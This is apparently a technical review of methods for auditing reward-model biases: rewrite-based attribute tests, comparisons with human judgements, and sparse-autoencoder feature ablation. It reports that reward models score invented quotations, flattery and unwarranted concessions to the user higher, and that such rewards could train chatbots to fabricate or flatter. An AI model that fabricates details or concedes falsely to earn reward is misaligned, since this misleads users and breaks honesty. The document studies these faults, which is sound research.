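The first two attributes lowered the reward, so neither was a bias. They probably survived because the judge so rarely chose answers that had them. Each figure comes from a small batch of prompts, which may be why the final test gave a larger effect for triple spacing, 1.16 on average across the rewriters. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that people would choose the triple-spaced answer about 76% of the time, but the judge chose it 2% of the time.

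Triple spacing leaves a rewriter almost no freedom, and a short program could do it just as well, so the attribute effect and the edit effect should be nearly equal. The extra spaces add characters and may change how the reward model tokenizes the text, but these changes are part of triple spacing itself.

The bias depends heavily on the topic. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on all 20 topics with 240 samples each. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.37 for conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 for workplace emails. The effect was clearly positive in eleven topics and clearly negative in seven. The average over all 20 was only about +0.07, so an audit that pooled the topics would have found almost no effect.

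### Invented quotations

Other questions were about plausible events that never happened. In one example, a user asks whether a newspaper corrected a poll only on its website, and the original answer declines to comment on specific articles. The rewriter adds that the newspaper's editor-in-chief, Jane Doe, said "That's false." Edits like this raised the reward by 1.10 to 1.29.

Wang and colleagues suspected that a broader preference explained this result. Before seeing the test results, they wrote their own attribute, which required specific invented details and subtly false information about the event. They told the rewriter not to turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal. The reward rose by 2.52, about twice as much as for quotations, and the judge's win rate was 0.156. They conclude that an attribute found by the search may be a special case of a more general bias, or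 may only be correlated with the actual bias.

The wider attribute has the same problem, because the edit adds detail and falsehood together and the reward model may be responding only to the detail. It may be unable to detect that the event is fictitious. An auditor could add true details to answers about real events and see whether the reward rises as much. Training against this reward model could encourage a chatbot to make things up in either case, but the correction depends on whether the model rewards specific detail or falsehood.

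Many of the original answers were also very short. Wang and colleagues print three randomly chosen pairs for each of five biases. For three of these biases (invented quotations, mistakes that get wrongdoers caught, and mental health referrals), eight of the nine originals are refusals or statements that something cannot be verified. One reads "I can't help with that." Adding a sentence about mental health professionals more than triples its length. The reward model may score a refusal higher when more text follows it, which could explain part of all three biases. Every rewriter would produce this effect, since none can add the attribute without adding a sentence.

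Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same Skywork model and four others in *One Bias After Another*. Their results suggest that length alone is not the explanation. The Skywork model was one of several newer reward models that tended to penalise longer solutions to maths problems. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Fein and colleagues inserted that phrase with a fixed template, so no rewriter could have changed anything else. An invented quotation also replaces doubt with an apparently firm answer. To separate the effects of length and confidence, an auditor could instead add a true sentence of the same length that admits uncertainty.

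### Four checks on the pairs

Wang and colleagues checked the quality of their pairs in four ways, all using language models or reward scores rather than human readers.

They first used gpt-5-mini to check whether the edited answers had the attribute. It judged that 77.3% did for long bullets, and between 91% and 99.9% did for each of the other 16 attributes. This check catches failed edits but not additional changes. They also counted how many originals already had the attribute, because they used the originals as the versions without it. The share was usually small, but it reached 33.1% for praising the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism. Adding an attribute to an answer that already has it should do little, so the measured effect is probably too small for attributes that many originals already had.

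They then checked whether the rewriters agreed. Across 4,320 edits, the changes in reward from any two rewriters had a correlation between 0.51 and 0.53. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, since each change is calculated by subtracting the score of the same original:

change for rewriter j = R(x, y′ⱼ) − R(x, y).

If the scores of the original and the two rewrites were all independent and equally variable, the two changes in score would still have a correlation of 0.5, because both are measured from the same original score. Real rewrites keep most of the original text, so their scores are far from independent. Even so, part of the correlation between their score changes may come from flaws in the originals that any rewriting would repair.

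They also compared the full distribution of changes for four attributes. For triple spaces, the three rewriters gave almost identical distributions. For claims that the chatbot learns continuously from its conversations, the distributions differed by more than chance would explain, although all three averages were positive. The four attributes do not include those on which the rewriters disagreed most, such as long bullets.

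The third check also used gpt-5-mini, which scored each edit's quality from 1 to 10. Between 95% and 99% of each rewriter's edits scored 9 or 10. The rubric reserves a 10 for edits that change nothing else, including length, tone and content. Adding a sentence to a five-word refusal seems unlikely to meet that standard, so the scorer may have treated whatever the attribute required as part of the attribute, in which case it would miss entailed changes.

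*RewardExplainer* reports similar scores for its own edits, and its examples show what such edits can change. In one, the rewriter had to add an invitation for the user to say which type of wave they meant. It replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with this invitation, and the reward rose by 2.47. When the rewriter deleted a similar invitation from a better answer and changed nothing else, the reward fell by only 0.31, so much of the 2.47 increase may have come from removing the irrelevant question. *RewardExplainer* also had two models score the same edits. They gave similar scores to careful edits, but for random edits made in place of a removal, one gave an average of 1.82 and the other 4.21.

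In the fourth check, one language model compared an original with its rewrite and guessed the intended attribute. A second model judged that 93% of the guesses had essentially the same meaning as the right answer, so the attribute was usually the most noticeable difference. But the first model could correctly name "an added quotation" without mentioning that the answer also lost its final full stop.

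None of these checks can find inferred changes, and they can also miss visible differences that matter only to the reward model, such as triple spaces, which a reader could easily dismiss as trivial. Similarity to a particular language model's writing may be another example. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 completions was of one language model's writing compared with that of other models, and correlated this with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was 0.11 for the Skywork model, and it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models with each of the five reward models tested. The study covered whole answers by Gemma, Llama, Qwen and other models, so the effect of a few words from gpt-5-mini is unknown, but those words could still introduce a collateral change that no reader would notice.

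It is feasible for people to check edits by hand. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a similar search for shortcuts in text classifiers, and one human reviewer checked 100 of its edits. The edits removed the intended feature in 98 cases and preserved the text's correct label in 94. Most of the six that failed to preserve the label had subtly shifted the text's meaning. A language model had already screened these edits, so unscreened edits would probably do worse.

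### Habits that rewriters share

If effects simply add up, the change in reward with rewriter j is

a + s + uⱼ,

where a is the attribute effect, s is the effect of collateral changes that every rewriter makes, and uⱼ is the effect of those peculiar to rewriter j. Using more rewriters averages out uⱼ, and disagreement between them shows how large it is. Neither says anything about s. For invented quotations, the results of 1.29, 1.24 and 1.10 suggest that a + s is about 1.2. They would look the same if a were 1.2 and s were zero, or the other way round.

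Entailed changes belong to s because every rewriter has to make them. Inferred changes also belong to s if every rewriter's version leads the reward model to the same inference. Incidental changes belong to s when the rewriters have the same habits, and language models share many habits. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that, in tests of more than 70 language models on open-ended questions, models from different families often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with the same phrases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies. Replacing the three rewriters with better models might therefore make the rewriters more alike.

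Auditors could choose rewriters that write differently from one another, instead of choosing them by company. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much two models' texts have in common by compressing them together and separately. Texts that share patterns compress better together. After correcting for how often each character appears, they compared 703 pairs of models on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance would produce, the most similar fifth of pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar fifth 0.086, so even very different models shared more errors than expected by chance. These were errors in answering questions, and nobody has shown that the measure also predicts shared editing habits.

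Some evidence suggests that general polish is not a large part of s in this audit. On the broad mix of prompts, adding emojis lowered the Skywork model's score by 2.20, exclamations by 1.02 and links by 0.84, and adding lists left it almost unchanged. If rewriting by itself added a lot to the scores, nearly every edit would appear to help. Polish could still matter for other edits, particularly since the formatting tests used stricter instructions. Having each of the three rewriters make a neutral edit would measure the effect of polish directly.

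### A fixed list of attributes

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) used a single rewriter, GPT-4o, and a fixed list of 15 attributes, including clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, they asked GPT-4o to make the higher-scoring of two answers to a prompt worse on that attribute, or the lower-scoring one better. They then counted how often the edit reversed the reward model's preference. A model trained on data about harmful requests was especially sensitive to harmlessness, which suggests that the method works. But the instruction also asked GPT-4o to make the edited answer better or worse than the other one overall, which encourages changes besides the named attribute. In the add-and-remove tests reported in *RewardExplainer*, attributes from this list passed 19% to 23% of the time, compared with 38%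 to 48% for the behaviours proposed by its own trained explainers.

Auditors who read the edits can still get precise findings from a broad attribute such as appropriateness. When GPT-4o had to make an evasive reply less appropriate, it often just inserted "the hell" into a question such as "What do you mean?" Jiang and colleagues collected 110 of these pairs and tested five reward models on them. The models preferred the rude version between 15% and 75% of the time. The edit changes little else, so these figures are good evidence of how the models treat this phrase, but much weaker evidence of how they treat appropriateness in general.

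## Comparison with human judgements of the same pairs

Rewriting twice, neutral edits and extra rewriters are all meant to bring the edit effect closer to the attribute effect. Another approach is to leave the pair as it is and ask people which completion they prefer. A reward model is supposed to predict people's choices, so if it scores one completion higher and people prefer the other, its prediction is wrong, whatever the edit changed.

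Bharadwaj and colleagues made this comparison for five attributes: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 queries for each. The queries for length, structure and jargon were single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Testing sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, which call for specific answers.

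GPT-4o answered each query and then produced the pair by double rewriting, as in RATE. Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs, and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged them. All four reward models were trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, so a bias they share may come from that data.

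### Skew and miscalibration

For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the attribute, and 0 otherwise. Let hᵢ be 1 if the majority of the three people prefer that version, and 0 otherwise. With N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σᵢ |mᵢ − hᵢ|.

Skew is how often the model favours the attribute, and the human skew is the average of hᵢ. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree. It is at least as large as the gap between the two skews and can be much larger. For example, if a model favours flattery in one half of the pairs and people favour it in the other half, both skews are 50% and the miscalibration is 100%.

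The table gives averages over the four reward models.

| Attribute | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below about 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Above 50% |
| Sycophancy | Somewhat below people's | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Above 50% |

The average miscalibration is 39.4%, and the limit for length follows from it. The average is the same in the version of the paper that Bharadwaj and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026.

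A high skew is not a fault by itself. The reward models chose the structured answer about nine times in ten, and so did people. A skew below 50% can still be too high. The reward models chose the plain version slightly more often than the jargon-filled one, but people did so more consistently. It would therefore be misleading to say that the models favour jargon.

The jargon figures also show how little the models' choices had to do with people's. If the two were unrelated, a model with a skew of 47.5% and people with a skew of 20.9% would disagree on

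0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 49%

of the pairs. The actual figure was above 50%. For length, unrelated choices would disagree 53% of the time, so the reward models did follow people's judgements to some extent there, while choosing the longer answer too often. For sycophancy, the skews are similar but the miscalibration is 40.6%, which means that models and people often chose the flattering version in different conversations.

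The language-model judges preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Audits such as the automated search described earlier use a language model to decide whether an attribute is undesirable. If that model favours flattery more than people do, the audit could fail to flag a bias towards flattery.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each attribute with the preferences on these pairs. The average correlation over the five attributes was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. For length, measured in tokens, the correlations were −0.09 and +0.67. These correlations use the size of the difference as well as its direction, but they don't isolate the attribute any better than the skews, because an answer with 200 extra tokens usually has more extra content than one with 20.

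### What the pairs contain

The paper illustrates each attribute with two short answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. These look like constructed examples, and they show how hard it is to vary one attribute at a time.

The "longer" answer grows from 10 words to 41. Besides the specific advice described earlier, it adds technical language, changing "strengthens muscles" to "muscular fortification through resistance training". It also adds a hedge, replacing the claim that exercise improves health with one that people "may experience" the benefits. This pair could illustrate jargon almost as well as length.

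The "flattering" answer praises the user for an insightful question. It also omits the original's mention that research supports the benefits, and exaggerates by saying that exercise "perfectly" matches the best health outcomes. Someone who prefers the original may be objecting to the flattery, the missing evidence or the overstatement. The structure pair is much cleaner, because the only changes are that three benefits in a sentence become a numbered list and a few words differ.

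The paper prints a shortened pair from the experiment as an example of vagueness. The query asks how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. The more specific answer is in paragraphs and discusses models such as BERT and GPT. The vague one is a list of eight bullet points, with labels such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", followed by a summary. The human majority preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher. However, the answers also differ in format, and these reward models scored the structured answer higher 89.5% of the time when structure was the attribute under test.

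The instructions to GPT-4o make such side effects likely. To make an answer vague, it had to write an overview that "sounds comprehensive" and covers a wider range of topics. To make it specific again, it had to explore one topic in depth at roughly the same length. Each pair therefore compares a broad answer with a deep one, and a reward model could favour the broad answer because it covers more. For jargon, GPT-4o had to write for a technical audience in one direction and for non-experts in the other, but it was not told to leave everything else unchanged.

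The appendix repeats the instruction for removing agreeable language where it should give the one for removing structure. This is probably a printing error. If GPT-4o had received the repeated instruction, most of the lists would have stayed in both versions, and neither people nor models would have had such a strong preference.

The training data give another reason to doubt that the reward models reward vagueness itself. In 47.9% of the 2,500 sampled training comparisons, exactly one answer was vague, and annotators chose it in only 4.4% of those. A model trained on such choices should learn to score vague answers lower, yet these models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of the audit's pairs. A language model labelled the training answers, and its labels may reflect a different sense of "vague" from the audit's. If the two senses match, the reward models were probably responding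 to something else in the rewrites, such as breadth or list formatting.

### Why the disagreement stands

The finding that the reward models and these people disagreed still holds, because both judged the same two texts, with the same bullet points, missing evidence and added advice. The people also read any incidental or entailed change that affected the score. The comparison covers inferred changes too. If a casual tone makes a medical answer seem less reliable, people can take account of that, and the comparison shows whether the reward model ends up with the same preference. An auditor can therefore check whether a reward model misjudges completions of this kind without isolating the effect of any one change.

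Explaining the disagreement is harder. Suppose an edit turns prose into a list and also removes some detail, and that the effects of these changes add together. The invented numbers below show two possible explanations for the same result.

| | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Account A:** list formatting | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Lost detail | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Total | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| **Account B:** list formatting | +0.9 | +0.2 |
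| Lost detail | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Total | +0.3 | −0.4 |

In both accounts, the reward model prefers the edited answer and people prefer the original. In account A, the reward model penalises the loss of detail too little. In account B, it treats detail exactly as people do but overvalues lists. If auditors described the edit as "making the answer vaguer", they would report a vagueness bias in both accounts, even though the reward model never rewards vagueness. A developer who then trained it to penalise vague answers would address the actual fault only in account A.

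To tell accounts A and B apart, the auditor could rewrite both answers as prose and have the reward model and new judges compare them. The gap between the reward model and people would remain 0.7 under account A and vanish under account B. The test would need more judges per pair, because three votes are too few to measure how strongly people prefer one answer.

Length has the same problem. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide a language-model judge's preference into desirability, which includes correctness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information, which depends on length. The reward models' higher skew for length could mean that they reward extra information more than people do, or that they penalise padding less.

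### Whether people are the right standard

People may react to a different part of the pair from the one the auditor has in mind. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that readers are more likely to believe a confident statement, and that complex language can make its writer seem knowledgeable. In the exercise example, some people might reject the longer answer because of the hedge. They would disagree with the reward model, but that would not show that people dislike long answers. Participants had to give a short written reason for each choice, so coding those reasons by topic would be an easy way to find out what they noticed.

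Other groups of people might also have chosen differently. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), annotators in several earlier projects tended to pick the longer answer, whereas people here picked it only about a third of the time. In the training sample, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the audit. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating an attribute makes it more noticeable. The rewrites may also have exaggerated the jargon, or the two groups may have had different tastes. A reward model could predict its own annotators' choices well and still do badly in this audit.

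For four attributes, the judges were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each study recruited 300 people for 300 judgements, so no single person's taste could dominate, but the participants could still share a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push raters in the same direction, and that checking whether they agree will not reveal this. Participants here earned $1 for a task of about four minutes, which may have made short, plain answers more attractive.

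Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, because the questions needed expert knowledge. They had already decided that favouring vague answers would be a clear flaw, and they could probably recognise which version was meant to be vague. The high miscalibration for vagueness is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary users than the figures for the other attributes.

### Ties and divided votes

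By the definition above, hᵢ is 0 when people prefer the original or call the pair a tie. Reward models almost never give two different texts exactly the same score. If people call a pair a tie and the model scores the edited version 0.01 higher, this counts as a disagreement. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that human judges chose "tie" more often than language models did, so the problem could affect many pairs. Shares of exactly 100 pairs would be whole percentages, so the figures of 33.7% and 20.9% suggest that the researchers left some pairs out of these counts, perhaps the ties.

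A majority vote also treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous verdict. If three people ignored the answers and flipped coins between them, there would still be a majority every time, and on average 75% of the votes would agree with it. Suppose that 60% of all people prefer one version of each pair. The majority of three randomly chosen people matches this wider preference with probability

3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.65,

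so a reward model that always chose the more popular version would have a miscalibration of about 35%. If 80% of people agreed on each pair, the figure would be about 10%. An average of 39.4% might therefore be bad or nearly unavoidable, depending on how divided people are.

Random votes cannot explain every result, because they would pull the human skew towards 50%, but the human skew for jargon was 20.9%. Unless many of the other votes were ties, people clearly preferred plain language in these pairs. The skews for length and jargon are therefore better evidence of a systematic difference than the miscalibration figures alone.

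Disagreement among judges can also be informative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that most disagreements between annotators came from factors such as unclear requests and response style rather than simple noise. A specialist and a beginner who ask the same question may reasonably want different amounts of jargon. A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot satisfy both, and a majority vote does not record the split.

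### How much 100 pairs can show

With 100 pairs, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for a miscalibration of 40% runs from about 31% to 50%. The Wilson interval works better in small samples than the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formula is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Adding more reward models does not remove this uncertainty, since they all score the same 100 pairs.

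Some of the results hold despite these margins. The gap between the reward models' and people's skew for jargon is about 27 points, plus or minus roughly 13, and the gap for length is about as certain. Miscalibration is clearly lower for structure than for the other attributes. But the difference between sycophancy, at 40.6%, and jargon, at just over 50%, could easily be due to chance, so the ranking doesn't give a developer good reason to fix one before the other.

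## Ablating internal features of a preference model

When people and a reward model disagree about an edited pair, an auditor cannot tell from their choices which of the changes caused the disagreement. The auditor can look for the cause inside the reward model by switching off the part that responds to a particular phrase, without changing the text. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) did this in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* with an open reward model, which they call a preference model. They found phrases that raised or lowered its scores for no good reason, then confirmed this by adding the phrases to short completions. Switching off the matching parts often removed only some of the resulting score difference. Their edits may have changed more than they intended, or they may not have found every part of the model that responds to the phrase.

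### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, with about 4,000 numbers per token in the model that Riggs and Brinkmann studied. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept, because it tends to be high on several unrelated kinds of text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes a common explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the model represents far more concepts than the list has numbers, each concept is a direction in the space of possible lists, and only a few concepts are present at any one token.

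A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that learns such directions from a large sample of a model's internal activity. Write h for the list of numbers at one token. The first half of the network, the encoder, calculates

f = ReLU(W (h − b) + c),

where W, b and c are learned numbers and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The result f has one entry for each feature, and most entries are zero. The second half, the decoder, uses the active features to rebuild the original list:

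ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, with its length fixed at 1. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Researchers do not specify the features in advance. They name a feature after training by reading the texts on which it is active, so a name such as "I don't know" is an interpretation and may be wrong.

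The penalty also makes feature values too small, a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature should have the value 1 and λ = 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest when f = ½. Setting this feature to zero would remove only half of what the model had represented. Rajamanoharan and colleagues largely solved this problem with the gated sparse autoencoder, which computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first step. Riggs and Brinkmann used a gated sparse autoencoder.

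Even a good autoencoder does not rebuild h exactly. The difference,

e = h − ĥ,

is the error term. In Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, it made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activity of a 70-million-parameter model. It can matter more than this suggests. When they removed the error terms from the main stream of activity between layers, the model's performance suffered severely.

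### Ablation and attribution patching

To ablate a feature, a researcher subtracts fᵢdᵢ from h wherever the feature is active and runs the remaining layers as usual. The ablation effect is

ablation effect = R(x, y with fᵢ = 0) − R(x, y).

A positive number means the feature had been lowering the score. Researchers usually leave the error term in place. *A is for Absorption* (2024) explains in its glossary that this prevents the autoencoder's mistakes from changing the output.

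Ablation leaves the completion's text unchanged, so an auditor who ablates an "I don't know" feature cannot accidentally correct a typo or drop a full stop, as they could when rewriting the completion. Ablation can also show what edits cannot, such as whether the reward model uses an internal count of words.

However, each ablation requires a separate run of the model, and a dictionary may have tens of thousands of features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient ∂R/∂fᵢ, which is the rate at which the score changes when the feature's value changes slightly. If that rate stayed the same all the way down to zero, the effect would be

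ablation effect ≈ −fᵢ · ∂R/∂fᵢ.

One forward pass through the model and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the method as a way to generate hypotheses for researchers to check with real interventions. A false alarm then leads to one extra check, but researchers may never discover a feature that the method misses. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found two kinds of failure that cause significant numbers of such misses.

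A hypothetical example shows how the estimate can miss a feature. Suppose a feature adds its own value to the score, up to a maximum of 1 point, and its current value is 3. Ablating it would lower the score by 1. But reducing the value slightly, from 3 to 2.9, doesn't change the score, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several values between zero and the current one. At 0, 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.5, by the change of −3 gives an estimate of −1.5. This is too large, but it would put the feature on the shortlist.

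In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared gradient estimates with real ablations in four language models, none of them a reward model. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on how a feature's activity varied with the output across ordinary prompts had the right sign in only 17% to 35%. For example, when features were ranked by how their activity varied with the output, ablating the top feature barely changed the probability that Gemma-2-9B would complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey with "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd feature raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. An auditor who looks for features that are active on high-scoring text could therefore easily choose ones that the reward model does not use.

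Ablating one feature also affects others. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single features in small language models and found that the set of active features at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases. This is fine if the auditor wants the feature's total effect on the score, which includes its effects through later features. But an auditor who ablates similar features at several layers and adds up the results may count the same effect more than once.

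### The preference model and its features

Riggs had tried the idea at a hackathon in October 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Features in Reward Models*, Wright and Smith (Riggs under another surname) ablated the features of one layer of a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model one at a time. Most of the features with the strongest effects lowered the score, including features for politics, fighting and pregnancy. Wright and Smith had looked at these features only briefly, and proposed a further test using two answers to a question about pregnancy. The answers would have the same content, but one would use plain terms and the other euphemisms. They could also differ in clarity and formality.

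The 2024 study used a reward model built from GPT-J, which EleutherAI's *GPT-J* describes as an open language model with six billion parameters. The reward model's training data came from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, which has about 160,000 pairs of completions labeled by which one people preferred. Brinkmann trained autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on six of the model's layers. In the later layers, the features were harder to interpret and the reconstructions were less accurate.

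To find the features that mattered most, Riggs and Brinkmann followed four steps:

1. Score the dataset's completions, leaving out the very longest texts, and keep the 2,000 pairs with the largest difference in score between the preferred and rejected completion.
2. Estimate every feature's effect by attribution patching, with four steps of integrated gradients.
3. Take the 300 features with the largest estimated effects and ablate them one at a time.
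4. Read the texts on which the strongest features are active, guess what each feature represents, and write new completions to test the guess.

Ablating 300 features instead of 32,000 cut the compute for the search by a factor of about 100. The shortlist could still miss features that matter mainly in the pairs the researchers left out. Many of the features they found, such as those for staying on topic and correct grammar, had sensible effects on the score, but they concentrated on the ones that looked like faults.

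### Five cases

The table summarises what happened when they ablated the features that matched each kind of text.

| Text in the completion | Effect on score | Features ablated | Did the gap close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lower | 1 | No |
| Repeated text | Lower | 2, then several more | Mostly |
| URLs | Lower | Up to 5 | No |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Higher | 4 | In some versions |
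| "You're right", "I stand corrected" | Higher | 3 | No |

A feature at layer 12 was strongly active on the word "know" after "I don't". In one pair from the dataset, ablating it raised the preferred completion's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected completion's score did not change because the feature was not active there. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an increase of 1.23 would turn an even choice into a 77% preference. But this pair comes from a list of the texts that ablation affected most, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

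Riggs and Brinkmann then wrote some answers themselves. "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than "Paris is the capital of France." and even lower than a joke about the user's mother. Ablating the feature raised the score wherever it was active, but did not eliminate the difference. They noticed that the answers with punctuation scored higher, and "I don't know" lacked the full stop that ended the sentence about Paris.

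For repeated text, one feature explained only part of the penalty. The researchers searched for others and found one that is active on punctuation after repeated text. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.14, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This is low, but well above the 0.016 or so that is typical of two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions. When the researchers ablated both features, three of the four test answers scored about the same, and the fourth still scored lower. They repeated the test with five questions and four paraphrases of the answers. Ablation had a large effect on exact repeats, a small effect on repeats in different words and none on answers without repetition, which suggests that they had interpreted the features correctly. A gap in scores remained after they also ablated the next few features.

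The reward model also had many features that penalised parts of URLs, such as "://" after "https" or the slash after ".com". An answer with a made-up URL scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Ablating the five strongest of these features did not remove the difference.

Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised the preference model's score considerably, although nobody in the conversation had thanked anyone. Four features matched the phrase, including one for punctuation after "thank you". Ablating all four returned the score to its original level for two of the edited versions of "The capital of France is Paris". For a similar edit to "France's capital is Paris", ablation lowered the score substantially but left it above the original. The scores of three control answers without the phrase did not change.

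The last case is the most worrying for training an honest chatbot. An answer scored much higher when it merely conceded that the user was right and the chatbot wrong. This held for questions about *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Ablating one feature for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right" lowered the score, but again removed only part of the increase.

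Features for famous people and film titles also had large effects in the dataset, but Riggs could not raise or lower scores by writing such names into new completions. Riggs suspects these features belong to a larger group of features for items in a list. If so, a name on its own would not reproduce the text they respond to.

### Two explanations for the remainder

Suppose that adding "You're right, I stand corrected." to an answer raises its score by 3.0 (the numbers are invented). Ablating the matching features in both versions reduces the difference to 1.0. The remaining 1.0 has two possible explanations.

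One possible explanation is that the edit also changed other things. The new sentence makes the answer longer, adds a comma and a full stop, and changes its ending. If the reward model gives 1.0 for these changes, the three features may be everything in the model that represents conceding to the user.

The other is that the features are incomplete. The autoencoder may have missed part of how the reward model represents the concession, or part may lie in features that nobody ablated. A general concept can be spread over several narrow features, which researchers call feature splitting. Riggs and Brinkmann suspected this for repeated text, and the many URL features fit the same pattern. *A is for Absorption* also defines a more awkward problem, feature absorption, in which a feature that seems to represent a clear concept fails to activate in some cases for no obvious reason. Some information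 may also have moved to other tokens before the layer where the researchers intervened.

The study has evidence for both explanations. The missing full stop after "I don't know" is a collateral change, and the researchers found that punctuation affected the score. But the gap for repeated text narrowed when they found another relevant feature, so the first feature had explained only part of the effect. The thank-you case is harder to explain by extra words and punctuation, because nearly the same addition left a remainder after one sentence about Paris and none after another. For that explanation to hold, the reward model would have to score the extra words differently in the two answers.

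An auditor could test the first explanation by adding a different sentence with the same length and punctuation, such as "It's Tuesday, I like bread." If this also raises the score by 1.0, the remainder is probably unrelated to conceding. This neutral edit is cruder than a paraphrase because the reward model may penalise the new sentence for being irrelevant.

The error term can help test the other explanation. Marks and colleagues treat it as another component of the model and estimate its effect on the output as they do for a feature. If much of the 1.0 passes through the error term, the dictionary is missing something that affects the score. This could be the concession, or just as well the full stop, so both explanations may be true of the same pair.

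Ablating features sometimes removes most of an unwanted attribute's influence. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the rate at which its answers matched the biography subject's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Gender is probably easier to remove than agreement with the user, because words such as "he" and "she" mark it clearly.

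### Checking edits with features

A commenter on the study asked what sparse autoencoders add to ordinary editing. Riggs answered that a hand-written alternative may unintentionally add or remove features that affect the score. For example, someone who only wants to shorten a completion may also remove the punctuation at the end. The rewriter made this mistake when it shortened the answer in the egg example.

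Riggs and Brinkmann had already proposed a remedy. Auditors would first find the features that affect the reward, and whenever they edited a completion, they would check which of these features had appeared or disappeared. The pair would still be imperfect, but auditors would know some of its flaws. The study did not develop this into a step-by-step procedure or test it.

The list of features limits how well the proposal works. If the dictionary has no feature for missing full stops, an edit that removes a full stop will appear to have changed only what was intended. An unexpected feature on the list is therefore more informative than the absence of one.

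Riggs and Brinkmann also point out that it is unclear which edit corresponds to ablating a feature. If a feature represents an exclamation mark, the matching edit might replace the mark with a full stop or delete it. These are two versions of the same treatment, and the reward model may score them differently. Ablation avoids this choice, but it may leave the model in a state that no real text would produce. The effects of an ablation and an edit can therefore differ even if the edit changes only what was intended and the dictionary is complete.

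### Objections to the study

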